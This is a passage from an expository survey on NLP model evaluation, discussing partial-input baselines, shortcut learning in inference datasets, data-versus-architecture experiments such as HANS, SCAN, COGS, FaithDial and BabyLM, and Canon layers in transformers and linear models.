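The success of a partial-input baseline proves that the data contain a cue, but the model whose failure needs explaining sees the whole item and may have learned to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this with teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. Someone who sees the whole of each example may still learn the intended skill, even though someone who sees only half would have to cheat.

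To test this, they trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on complete SNLI items. They then took test items that a simpler model could solve with shortcuts and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one item, the premise described a girl and her ox in a green field, and the hypothesis was that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, which changed the right label from contradiction to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before.

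RoBERTa usually changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment. The average was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. The model clearly used the premise, so the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that models ignore the premise, is wrong. The 18-point drop may mean that it also relied partly on shortcuts, or that the rewritten items were harder.

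Gururangan and colleagues' results can also be read this way. One of the best models scored 93.4% on items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They argued from this gap that models relied heavily on shortcuts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would have failed the second group of items, and this one got most of them right.

Failing to find a shortcut with one baseline doesn't prove that the data have none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair A and B meant entailment, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neutral. No single code word predicted the label, so a model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding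 either sentence.

SNLI contains milder cases. Adding just the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously failed. For example, it learned to predict contradiction when the premise noun was "camera" and the hypothesis contained "crying", presumably because people in photos usually smile at the camera.

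Dataset makers still use these baselines as evidence of quality. Two models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29% on *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture. Because random guessing would score 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple shortcuts. Feng and colleagues' results show why this conclusion should cover only the kind of shortcut tested. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of a commonsense test, reduced the accuracy that models could reach when prompted with only the choices. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the choices, it scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original test.

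A better test of whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that read the record of an agent's work and identify where the agent went wrong. It moves one cue in the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method that works on many datasets. They replaced each item's premise with one from another item chosen at random, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label. They then measured how often a model changed its earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". On MultiNLI, 12 models did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often ignored the premise. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset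 with weaker shortcuts, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time.

Models didn't always rely on strong cues. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, a model could do very well without the complete input. Yet models trained on complete items detected a swapped passage at least 97% of the time. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on cues depends mainly on the dataset. Their results support this for the models they tested, but those were all transformers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of architecture.

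Even this method can miss a shortcut. A model that only counts shared words would also change its answer when given an unrelated premise, because the two sentences would then share few words.

A model may use a shortcut even if its architecture could have learned the task from better data. To find out whether it could, researchers need to train the architecture on suitable examples as well as test it, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro explain in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020). Elazar and colleagues did this with T5-large, a transformer that detected a swapped premise 71.5% of the time on MultiNLI. After they added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to its training data, its detection rate rose to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%.

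## Experiments that change the data and keep the architecture

When new training data alone stop a model from failing, as they did when T5-large was ignoring the premise, the architecture could learn the right behaviour. It is hard to be sure that the model has learned it, though, because a retrained model can also pass a test by learning a new shortcut.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A challenge set is a test built to expose a suspected weakness, often by altering existing items. A low score doesn't show whether the model was unable to learn the skill or never needed it in training. To find out which, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, train a model on the original dataset and test it on both the original test and the challenge set. They then train it further on a small number of challenge examples, up to 1,000, and repeat both tests.

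If the model now does well on both the original and challenge tests, its earlier failure probably came from a lack of variety in the original data, not from the architecture. If neither score changes, Liu and colleagues infer a weakness in the model. If the score on the original test falls, the challenge examples conflict with the original data, perhaps because the challenge set contains shortcuts of its own.

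They tried this on six challenge sets. Five test natural language inference, and other researchers had made them mostly by altering MultiNLI items. The sixth tests reading comprehension. In the table, "gap" means the difference, before the extra training, between a model's scores on the original test and the challenge set. ESIM is a recurrent inference model, and BiDAF answers questions about a passage.

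| Challenge set | What its makers did | Effect of the extra training | Original test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled a word | Little improvement | Unchanged |
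| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" to the premise five times | Little improvement | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Wrote items that compare quantities | ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples | Fell |

A second model for each task showed similar trends. The word-overlap and negation results are the clearest evidence that the training data was at fault. One hundred examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, were enough to teach ESIM to ignore an irrelevant phrase.

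The evidence of model weakness is less convincing. ESIM started with only a 2.5-point gap on length mismatch. The spelling result is more persuasive, because Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that processes individual letters, and it improved just as little.

### Learning the challenge set instead of the skill

Nobody should expect a model to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and ESIM almost certainly didn't. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, none of which involves comparing numbers, correctly label 82% of the 7,596 numerical items:

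- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This gets all 1,235 such items right.
- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This gets 2,532 of 2,664 right.
- If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This gets 2,466 of 3,697 right.

BiDAF probably learned something equally shallow. The misleading sentence in Adversarial SQuAD always comes last, so a model can do better by ignoring the end of every passage. That would also explain why BiDAF did worse on ordinary passages.

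In these two cases, the drop in the original scores was a warning. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a closed gap is inconclusive even when those scores don't fall, because the extra training examples and the test items come from the same source. They generated inference items from templates so that they could train BERT on one kind of example and test it on another.

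One set of items concerned verbs such as "lend". If some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it doesn't follow that they have promised to lend Italy. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, got only 2% of these contradictions right, and training on 4,000 further examples raised its accuracy to about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs missing from the extra examples, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones, so BERT needed complex examples too.

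BERT did well on numerical reasoning after about 10,000 examples, which by Liu and colleagues' criteria points to a fault in MultiNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. On numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect it had memorized which numbers are larger than which, and 20 numbers form only 400 ordered pairs.

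Rozen and colleagues may go too far in calling this an inherent weakness of the model. Training on 20 numbers does little to push a model toward a general rule, and they didn't show that any other architecture would learn one from the same examples. Their results also suggest that if BERT needed 10,000 examples to learn to compare numbers within a range, a model that fails to improve after 1,000 may just need more.

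### Word order and the HANS challenge set

MultiNLI contains the shared-word shortcut from the burrito example. When all the words of a hypothesis also appear in the premise, the label is nearly always "entailment". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set for which this rule fails. For instance, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer", but BERT labeled the pair "entailment".

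Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations. BERT might not have learned the necessary grammar from pretraining, or it might have learned the grammar but fail to use it because MultiNLI has few examples in which word order changes the answer. If BERT has already learned the grammar, a few examples of one construction should help with others too; otherwise, it would have to learn each construction separately.

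"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" describes training pairs made by swapping the subject and object of hypotheses from MultiNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled "not entailed". Adding 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 training items raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS items where shared words wrongly suggest entailment. Guessing gives 50% on these items. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

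The improvement extended to constructions that the new pairs didn't contain. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on certain items with relative clauses, and from 41% to 89% on items with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". Scrambling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from disruption alone.

Passive sentences were an exception. BERT still labeled "The managers were advised by the athlete" as entailing "The managers advised the athlete", and its accuracy on such items reached only 13%. Training on passives helped even less (1%). Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the grammar needed for passives, though a much larger set of examples might supply it. The extra training also made BERT less accurate on items where shared words do indicate entailment.

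Training on HANS-like examples gave similarly mixed results. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that when some constructions were held out of training, BERT learned to reject the shortcut in some of these but may still rely on it in others.

### More verbs for SCAN

Some benchmarks test whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a model must translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in longer commands. The test set consists of longer commands with "jump". Standard recurrent networks and transformers scored close to zero, and researchers responded by designing specialized architectures.

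In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added to the training set verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar. They removed enough old examples to keep the set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs rose, both standard architectures improved to nearly perfect accuracy. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after only 2,000 examples, compared with about 13,200 in the original set.

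With only three verbs besides "jump", a model can treat each as a special case. With many, it is easier to learn one rule for all of them. Patel and colleagues found that the models' internal representation of "jump" then moved closer to those of the other verbs. Each new verb had to appear in several commands, and the models struggled when 60% of the new verbs appeared in only one longer command.

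Another experiment suggests that the original training set can undo a rule the model has already learned. Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It generalized very poorly when the second round of training could change the whole network, but nearly perfectly when only the layers that represent input words and choose output words could change.

### Notation in COGS

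COGS, a semantic parsing benchmark from 2020, appeared to show an even more basic failure. A model reads a sentence such as "Mia ate a cake" and writes a logical formula in which x_1 stands for the eating, x_3 stands for the cake, and separate terms identify Mia as the eater and x_3 as the food. The numbers are word positions counted from zero. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the gold label character for character, so replacing x_3 with x_46 throughout would make it wrong even though the meaning would be the same.

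*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) found that much of the difficulty came from this notation. Dropping the "x_" before each number raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name the model had seen only in isolation.

Nested sentences, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", were harder. The training set has up to two levels of nesting and the test set has three to twelve, so the test sentences are longer and their formulas contain position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which added the higher numbers but no deeper nesting. A recurrent network and a transformer had both scored close to zero on nested clauses, but after this change they did better than the best published systems.

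The hardest items had a modifier on the subject, as in "The cake on the plate burned", but the training data had modifiers only on objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The transformer and the recurrent network both scored 0% on these items. Wu and colleagues then moved some objects in the training data to the front of the sentence and inserted the filler word "um", so that modifiers occurred at more positions. The transformer's score rose to 20.5% and the recurrent network's to 8.7%.

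Adding sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" worked better, raising the transformer's score to 24.7% and the recurrent network's to 54.9%. But these sentences also contain subjects with modifiers, which the original training set lacked. Wu and colleagues doubt that the original test was fair, since a learner who sees modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them. This is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, and part of the improvement came from resolving it rather than from tidying the notation.

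Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses random numbers instead of word positions and accepts any consistent renaming. It is still very difficult. On modified subjects, the recurrent network scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%, even though the training set had grown from about 24,000 examples to 136,000. Scores rose when the position numbers were restored, so the old notation had also contained useful cues. The notation explains why scores were zero, but not all of the difficulty. The training data and the gold labels use the same notation, so most of these changes affect both at once, and it is hard to separate the training-data fault from the measurement fault.

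### Rewriting the dialogue replies

The audit of Wizard of Wikipedia left open whether unsupported replies in the training conversations cause models to make unsupported claims. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having crowd workers rewrite the replies. In one conversation, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply was "I absolutely love to surf". In the rewritten reply, the speaker explains that a bot can't surf, then describes surfing using the supplied text.

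The workers edited 84.7% of the replies in about 5,600 conversations. In a check of 500 edited replies, 5.6% were unsupported, compared with 71.4% of the originals. Dziri and colleagues then trained the same transformer, T5, on each version and had three people rate 200 of its replies.

| Training data | Method | Unsupported replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary training | 55.8 |
| Original | Control tokens | 44.2 |
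| Original | Dropping examples the model finds hard to predict | 42.5 |
| Rewritten | Ordinary training | 23.2 |
| Rewritten | Control tokens | 20.8 |
| Rewritten | Dropping examples the model finds hard to predict | 24.2 |

In human ratings, rewriting the data lowered the rate of unsupported replies by 32.6 percentage points, while the better of the two training methods lowered it by 13.3. Those methods made little difference on the rewritten data. An automatic grader measured a larger drop from rewriting, from 46.5% to 4.3%, but Dziri and colleagues had trained it on labels and replies from the same project, so the human ratings are more trustworthy.

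The benefit also carried over to other conversations. On TopicalChat, 71.4% of T5's replies were unsupported after training on TopicalChat's own data, compared with 41.0% after training on the rewritten Wizard of Wikipedia. However, raters found the second model somewhat less cooperative, scoring it 3.07 on a four-point scale compared with 3.53 for the first.

This is strong evidence that the original conversations caused many of the unsupported replies. They weren't the only cause, since T5 still produced 23.2% unsupported replies after training on data with 5.6%. The experiment can't show how much of the remainder comes from the architecture.

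### Better-looking data that did not help

People who rewrite a dataset usually have a theory about what is wrong with it, and the theory can be mistaken. Counterfactual editing seemed a promising way to remove shortcuts from SNLI. *PairCFR* (2024) reports that workers revised the premise or hypothesis of 2,266 items so that the label changed, producing 9,064 new items. In theory, pairing the original items with their revisions should help exclude wrong rules.

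In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on counterfactually edited data generalized no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. Matching the amount of data is important because almost any extra examples might help a model trained on only a couple of thousand.

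Changing how people write inference items from the start has also had disappointing results. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compares training sets of 8,500 items collected under different instructions. Giving workers an existing sentence to edit largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without introducing a strong new one. Yet the new instructions did not produce better training data, so removing a known shortcut evidently isn't enough to improve it.

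The most careful negative result concerns adversarial data collection, in which people write questions that a current model gets wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. All workers used the same pool of Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. For each passage, the researchers used equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions as training data.

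Training on adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial questions. On an earlier set of questions designed to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa exactly matched the gold answer 21.9% of the time after training on adversarial questions and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On 12 other question-answering datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT scored significantly higher with it on nine of the 12, by more than 10 points on six. On a biomedical dataset, BERT scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

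The exception was DROP, a dataset whose makers had also written questions adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on a random sample of the questions written to fool BERT, and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions. This may be because workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, which BERT probably answered well, and more that required numerical reasoning, which DROP also tests.

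Models also tended to do better when trained on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions than when trained only on the questions that had fooled the model.

With the architecture fixed, the instructions given to question writers raised or lowered scores by more than 10 points, which is consistent with data being important. But the results undermine the assumption that data are better if they are harder or free of a known shortcut.

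### Swapping the whole pretraining corpus

The largest data decision for current models is which text to use for pretraining. Its effect is hard to judge from published models because they usually differ in size, architecture and training budget as well as data.

DataComp-LM (2024) was an early attempt to isolate the effect of the choice of training data. It fixed the training procedure and had researchers compare ways of filtering one large pool of web text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) instead compare nine finished corpora. They trained transformers of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer, architecture and training procedure for every corpus. Differences between models of the same size and training budget therefore come from the corpus, apart from chance variation between runs.

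After training on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged between 47% and 64% on 11 tests of language understanding and knowledge. The model trained on the English part of Common Corpus, which contains only permissively licensed text, scored lowest, and the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, a selection of high-quality web text, scored highest.

Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on the three strongest corpora for longer, to a trillion tokens. The model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 67%, 3 points above the model trained on DataComp-LM's corpus and 7 points above the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At 300 billion tokens it had already scored 64%, more than the 60% that the FineWeb-Edu model scored at a trillion.

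Another team trained models of the same size with a different procedure and slightly more text. Its models scored about 3 points lower when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 4 points lower when trained on C4. Scores varied much more across the nine corpora, by 17 points. But both teams used competent modern procedures, while the makers of some corpora chose text more for its licensing than for its quality, so the comparison is biased toward showing a larger effect from data.

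Part of the corpus effect may also come from familiarity with the format of the tests. Training on MixtureVitae, a corpus with many instructions and worked problems, gave an average score of 56%, almost the same as the 57% from training on FineWeb-Edu. MixtureVitae led by a wide margin on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (39% against 26%) and CommonsenseQA (49% against 21%), but FineWeb-Edu averaged higher on the other nine (64% against 59%). Which corpus ranks higher therefore depends on which benchmarks are in the average.

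The ranking of corpora can also change with model size. MixtureVitae came eighth of nine for the smallest models and fourth for the largest. The order of the more conventional web corpora was much steadier, with rank correlations between sizes of at least 0.886. All of these models are far smaller than leading systems. Nezhurina and colleagues also didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so small differences between corpora may not be reliable.

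### What a fixed architecture leaves untested

Removing a failure by changing only the data proves that the architecture could do the task and that better data were enough to make it do so. The architecture may still have contributed to the failure, because the experiment tests only one architecture, and a different one might have succeeded on the old data.

On SCAN, Patel and colleagues' standard models needed many more verbs to generalize, but some of the specialized architectures could already do so from the original three. Patel and colleagues accept that those architectures have a stronger inductive bias for the task. Either adding verbs or changing the architecture can therefore remedy the same failure.

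A change of model also helps on HANS. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) trained two versions of BERT on the same MultiNLI data, without any swapped sentences. On items with misleading shared words, the smaller version scored 54.7% and the larger 83.4%, although they were less than two points apart on MultiNLI. The larger version has twice as many layers, so this is an effect of size more than of the architectural differences this field usually compares. ESIM, the recurrent model, scored 1.6%, but it also lacked BERT's pretraining.

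The larger BERT improved from 3.6% to 29.8% even on passive sentences, where Min and colleagues' new data had helped least. Both versions scored close to zero on sentences joined by "or". They incorrectly labeled "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" as entailing "The actor helped the lawyers".

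## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the data

To measure the effect of an architecture, researchers train models with different architectures on the same text and compare the results. The models should also match in size and in the amount of computation used in training, and each needs suitable training settings. A poorly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters, can make a good design look bad.

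### Small changes to the transformer

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these designs in one codebase to find out why. They trained each on the same web text and, where possible, matched its size or computation to that of a standard model with 223 million parameters. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

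Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly minor, such as a different activation function (a simple formula applied to the numbers inside each layer), or they made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes came from researchers who had worked in the same codebase, so a published gain may depend on details of the code. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 designs to check the new versions for mistakes, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

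Narang and colleagues gave nearly every design the same training settings, because they wanted to find improvements that work without special tuning. This may have penalized designs that need different settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment with 19 mostly newer modifications. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. To measure chance variation, they trained the standard model with three random seeds, and its average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

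After Zhao and colleagues allowed for making 19 comparisons, only two modifications raised the average by more than chance could easily explain. Softpick, which gives zero attention to any position that would otherwise get less than an equal share, added 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep numbers inside the model within a stable range, added 0.7 points, but at 3 billion parameters its training broke down with all three seeds.

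Even Softpick's gain is uncertain, because three runs give only a rough estimate of chance variation. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that allows for this and got a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19, the number of comparisons, gives about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some modifications did serious harm. Sigmoid attention, which drops the requirement that attention weights add up to 1, lowered the average from 48% to 32%. Its error in predicting text rose by only 2.4%, so comparing prediction error alone would have missed most of the damage. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each design, so different settings might have reduced the harm. Still, it seems much easier to damage a standard transformer with a small change than to improve it.

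### Contests with a fixed number of words

New architectures have done better in the BabyLM challenges, a series of contests to train language models on little text. The usual limit is 100 million words, more than a child hears by age 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first contest, which drew 162 models from 31 teams.

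The best systems used LTG-BERT, a version of BERT that combines several earlier changes to the transformer, such as extra normalization and separate handling of a word's content and position. The winner, ELC-BERT, also fed each layer a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. It scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.60 for the organizers' best baseline and 0.71 for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens.

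ELC-BERT's lead over Llama 2 depended on how the organizers built the benchmark. One of its tests measures inductive bias by fine-tuning a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checking which rule the model learned. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on this test and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Without this test, Llama 2 would have scored slightly higher overall.

ELC-BERT's lead over the baselines is also hard to credit to architecture alone. When trained on 10 million words, it scored 0.66, higher than the best baseline trained on 100 million. But its training made more than 2,000 passes over the smaller corpus and more than 450 over the larger one, compared with 20 for the baselines. Warstadt and colleagues think the architecture played a large role, because the winning teams' own baselines, which used it, also did well. Zhao and colleagues tested DenseFormer, a similar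 connection between layers, in much larger models and found no clear effect.

The most popular approach was curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the training text from easy to hard. Thirteen teams tried it, mostly without consistent improvement. Other changes to the data helped. The winner of a third track, which also allowed material other than text, made new training examples by combining passages from different contexts. Several teams benefited from training on shorter passages.

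Entrants in the BabyLM contests could change the architecture, the training objective and the processing of the text at once, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of any one of them. In the second contest, entrants could also choose their own text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the existing architecture a team started from had no statistically significant effect on its score, but new datasets, new objectives and modifications to the architecture did. Scores also rose with the amount of computation.

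For the third contest, the organizers limited training to about ten passes through the corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that new architectures and training objectives again did best. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach but not among the most effective. Under this limit, more computation was no longer clearly associated with higher scores in the two text-only tracks.

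No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organizers had retrained as a baseline. GPT-BERT builds on LTG-BERT and learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry.

The organizers trained their GPT-BERT and GPT-2 baselines on the same corpus for the same ten passes, which allows a closer comparison. A version of GPT-BERT that spent about 94% of its training on next-word prediction, GPT-2's only objective, scored up to 62.0, compared with GPT-2's 55.4. But GPT-BERT's peak learning rate was 140 times as high as GPT-2's, and the organizers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline, so better tuning might account for part of the gap.

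The 2026 contest, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), has a similar problem. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine benchmarks with a new form of attention. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't controlled, since its models have up to three times as many parameters as the baseline and a different training recipe.

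### Linear models and Canon layers

The modifications that Narang and Zhao tested kept most of the transformer intact. A linear model makes a larger change by replacing attention with a fixed-size memory, a grid of numbers that it updates after each token. The model reads only from this grid, so the work per token stays constant as the text gets longer, whereas in a transformer it grows.

Linear models differ mainly in how they update this memory. Gated linear attention (GLA) decays the old contents and adds the new item. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory returns for that item, then adds only a correction. If the memory returns 3 and the right value is 5, Gated DeltaNet adds up to 2, while GLA adds 5 to whatever remains of the 3. Mamba2 uses another update rule, in which the current token also determines what the memory keeps.

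In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu compared these designs with transformers and proposed a small addition called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Inside a model, each token t has a list of numbers, hₜ. A Canon layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the model learns the weights w₀ to w₃ in training. Suppose the first entry is 2 for the current token and 1, 0 and 4 for the three before it, going backwards. With weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, the new first entry is 2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 3.7.

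This kind of mixing helps a model recall what followed an earlier word. Suppose a text contains "Ana Lopez" and later "Ana" again, and the model should predict "Lopez". The position of the first "Ana" has no access to the words after it, so a transformer uses one layer of attention to copy information about "Ana" to the position of "Lopez", and a later layer to find that position when "Ana" appears again. A Canon layer does the copying directly, which leaves attention available for other computations.

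All three linear models already had some short-range mixing. Allen-Zhu's version adds it at up to four points in each layer, which increases a transformer's parameter count by at most 0.15%.

Allen-Zhu tested the designs at a scale common in academic research, training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Changing the random seed could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, and most differences between architectures were no larger than that. A few differences stood out. For example, linear models did worse on tests that require finding information in a passage.

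Small models trained on artificial tasks gave clearer results. In one task, a model reads a set of links, such as A to B and B to C, and must identify the point reached after following several of them. Canon layers at least doubled the number of links that transformers could follow. But a change that helps on an artificial task may not help when models are trained on ordinary text, so Allen-Zhu repeated the comparison with much larger models.

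### The 64 larger runs

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were transformers based on Meta's Llama design, half of them with Canon layers. The other 48 were linear models, with and without Canon layers. Each model trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, except for four of the smallest transformers, which trained on two trillion. Training one 8-billion-parameter model cost about $100,000.

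Allen-Zhu trained each model with and without Canon layers on the same text, in the same order and with the same random seed. The linear models also had to be matched with one another, because their usual versions differ in more than the update rule. By default, Gated DeltaNet has 1.5 times as much memory as GLA, and Mamba2 has twice as much as GLA. Allen-Zhu gave all three the same amount of memory and divided their parameters in the same way, and also improved GLA and Gated DeltaNet. Matching them required a substantial change to Mamba2, so the results may not apply to its usual form.

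A weak baseline can make a new design look good. Allen-Zhu therefore trained every model at its two or three best learning rates, chosen in an earlier, wider search. The baseline, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer, scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget.

The benefit of Canon layers became visible in these larger runs. The table shows the transformers' average scores on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with the better learning rate chosen for each benchmark.

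| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary transformer (%) | With Canon layers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 |

Allen-Zhu didn't repeat runs with different seeds because of the cost, but comparing the models at several learning rates provides a partial check. The Canon model did better in all eight pairs of runs matched for size, number of tokens and learning rate. If Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen one time in 256.

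A gain of about one point can correspond to a large reduction in training. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average across 13 benchmarks rose more from adding Canon layers than from doubling the amount of training text, although the longer runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates.

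The choice of training text had a larger effect than Canon layers did. Nvidia's model scored 7 points higher on a similar average when trained on Nemotron-CC instead of FineWeb-Edu.

The gain may not come entirely from the mixing of neighbouring tokens. The Canon transformers also encoded word positions differently, and Allen-Zhu didn't test the two changes separately at this scale. It is also unclear why the gain became visible in the larger runs. They used better text and at least ten times as many tokens as the earlier ones, and either change could be the reason. The measured effect of an architecture may therefore depend on the data, even when every model in the comparison is trained on the same text.

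Canon layers also changed the ranking of the linear models. Gated DeltaNet scored higher than GLA at every size without them, by up to 1.1 points, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other once Canon layers were added. Gated DeltaNet's correction rule may therefore have helped on these benchmarks mostly by improving access to the last few tokens, which Canon layers do more simply. A researcher who compared only the original versions would probably have concluded that the correction rule improves long-term memory.

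### A weakness that average scores hide

With Canon layers, the linear models GLA and Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher on the 13 benchmarks than the Canon transformers at every size. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge from training, so Allen-Zhu also tested whether the models could find a fact in their input.

Each item in this test gives the birth years of five people in ordinary sentences, separated by stretches of unrelated Wikipedia text. The model must then give the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would be correct 20% of the time. The table shows the results for the models with 8 billion parameters.

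| Test | Transformers (%) | Linear models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average on 13 benchmarks | 66.9 to 67.7 | 67.2 to 68.2 |
| Birth years, no unrelated text | At least 99.1 | At least 99.1 |
| Birth years, 500 unrelated tokens | At least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
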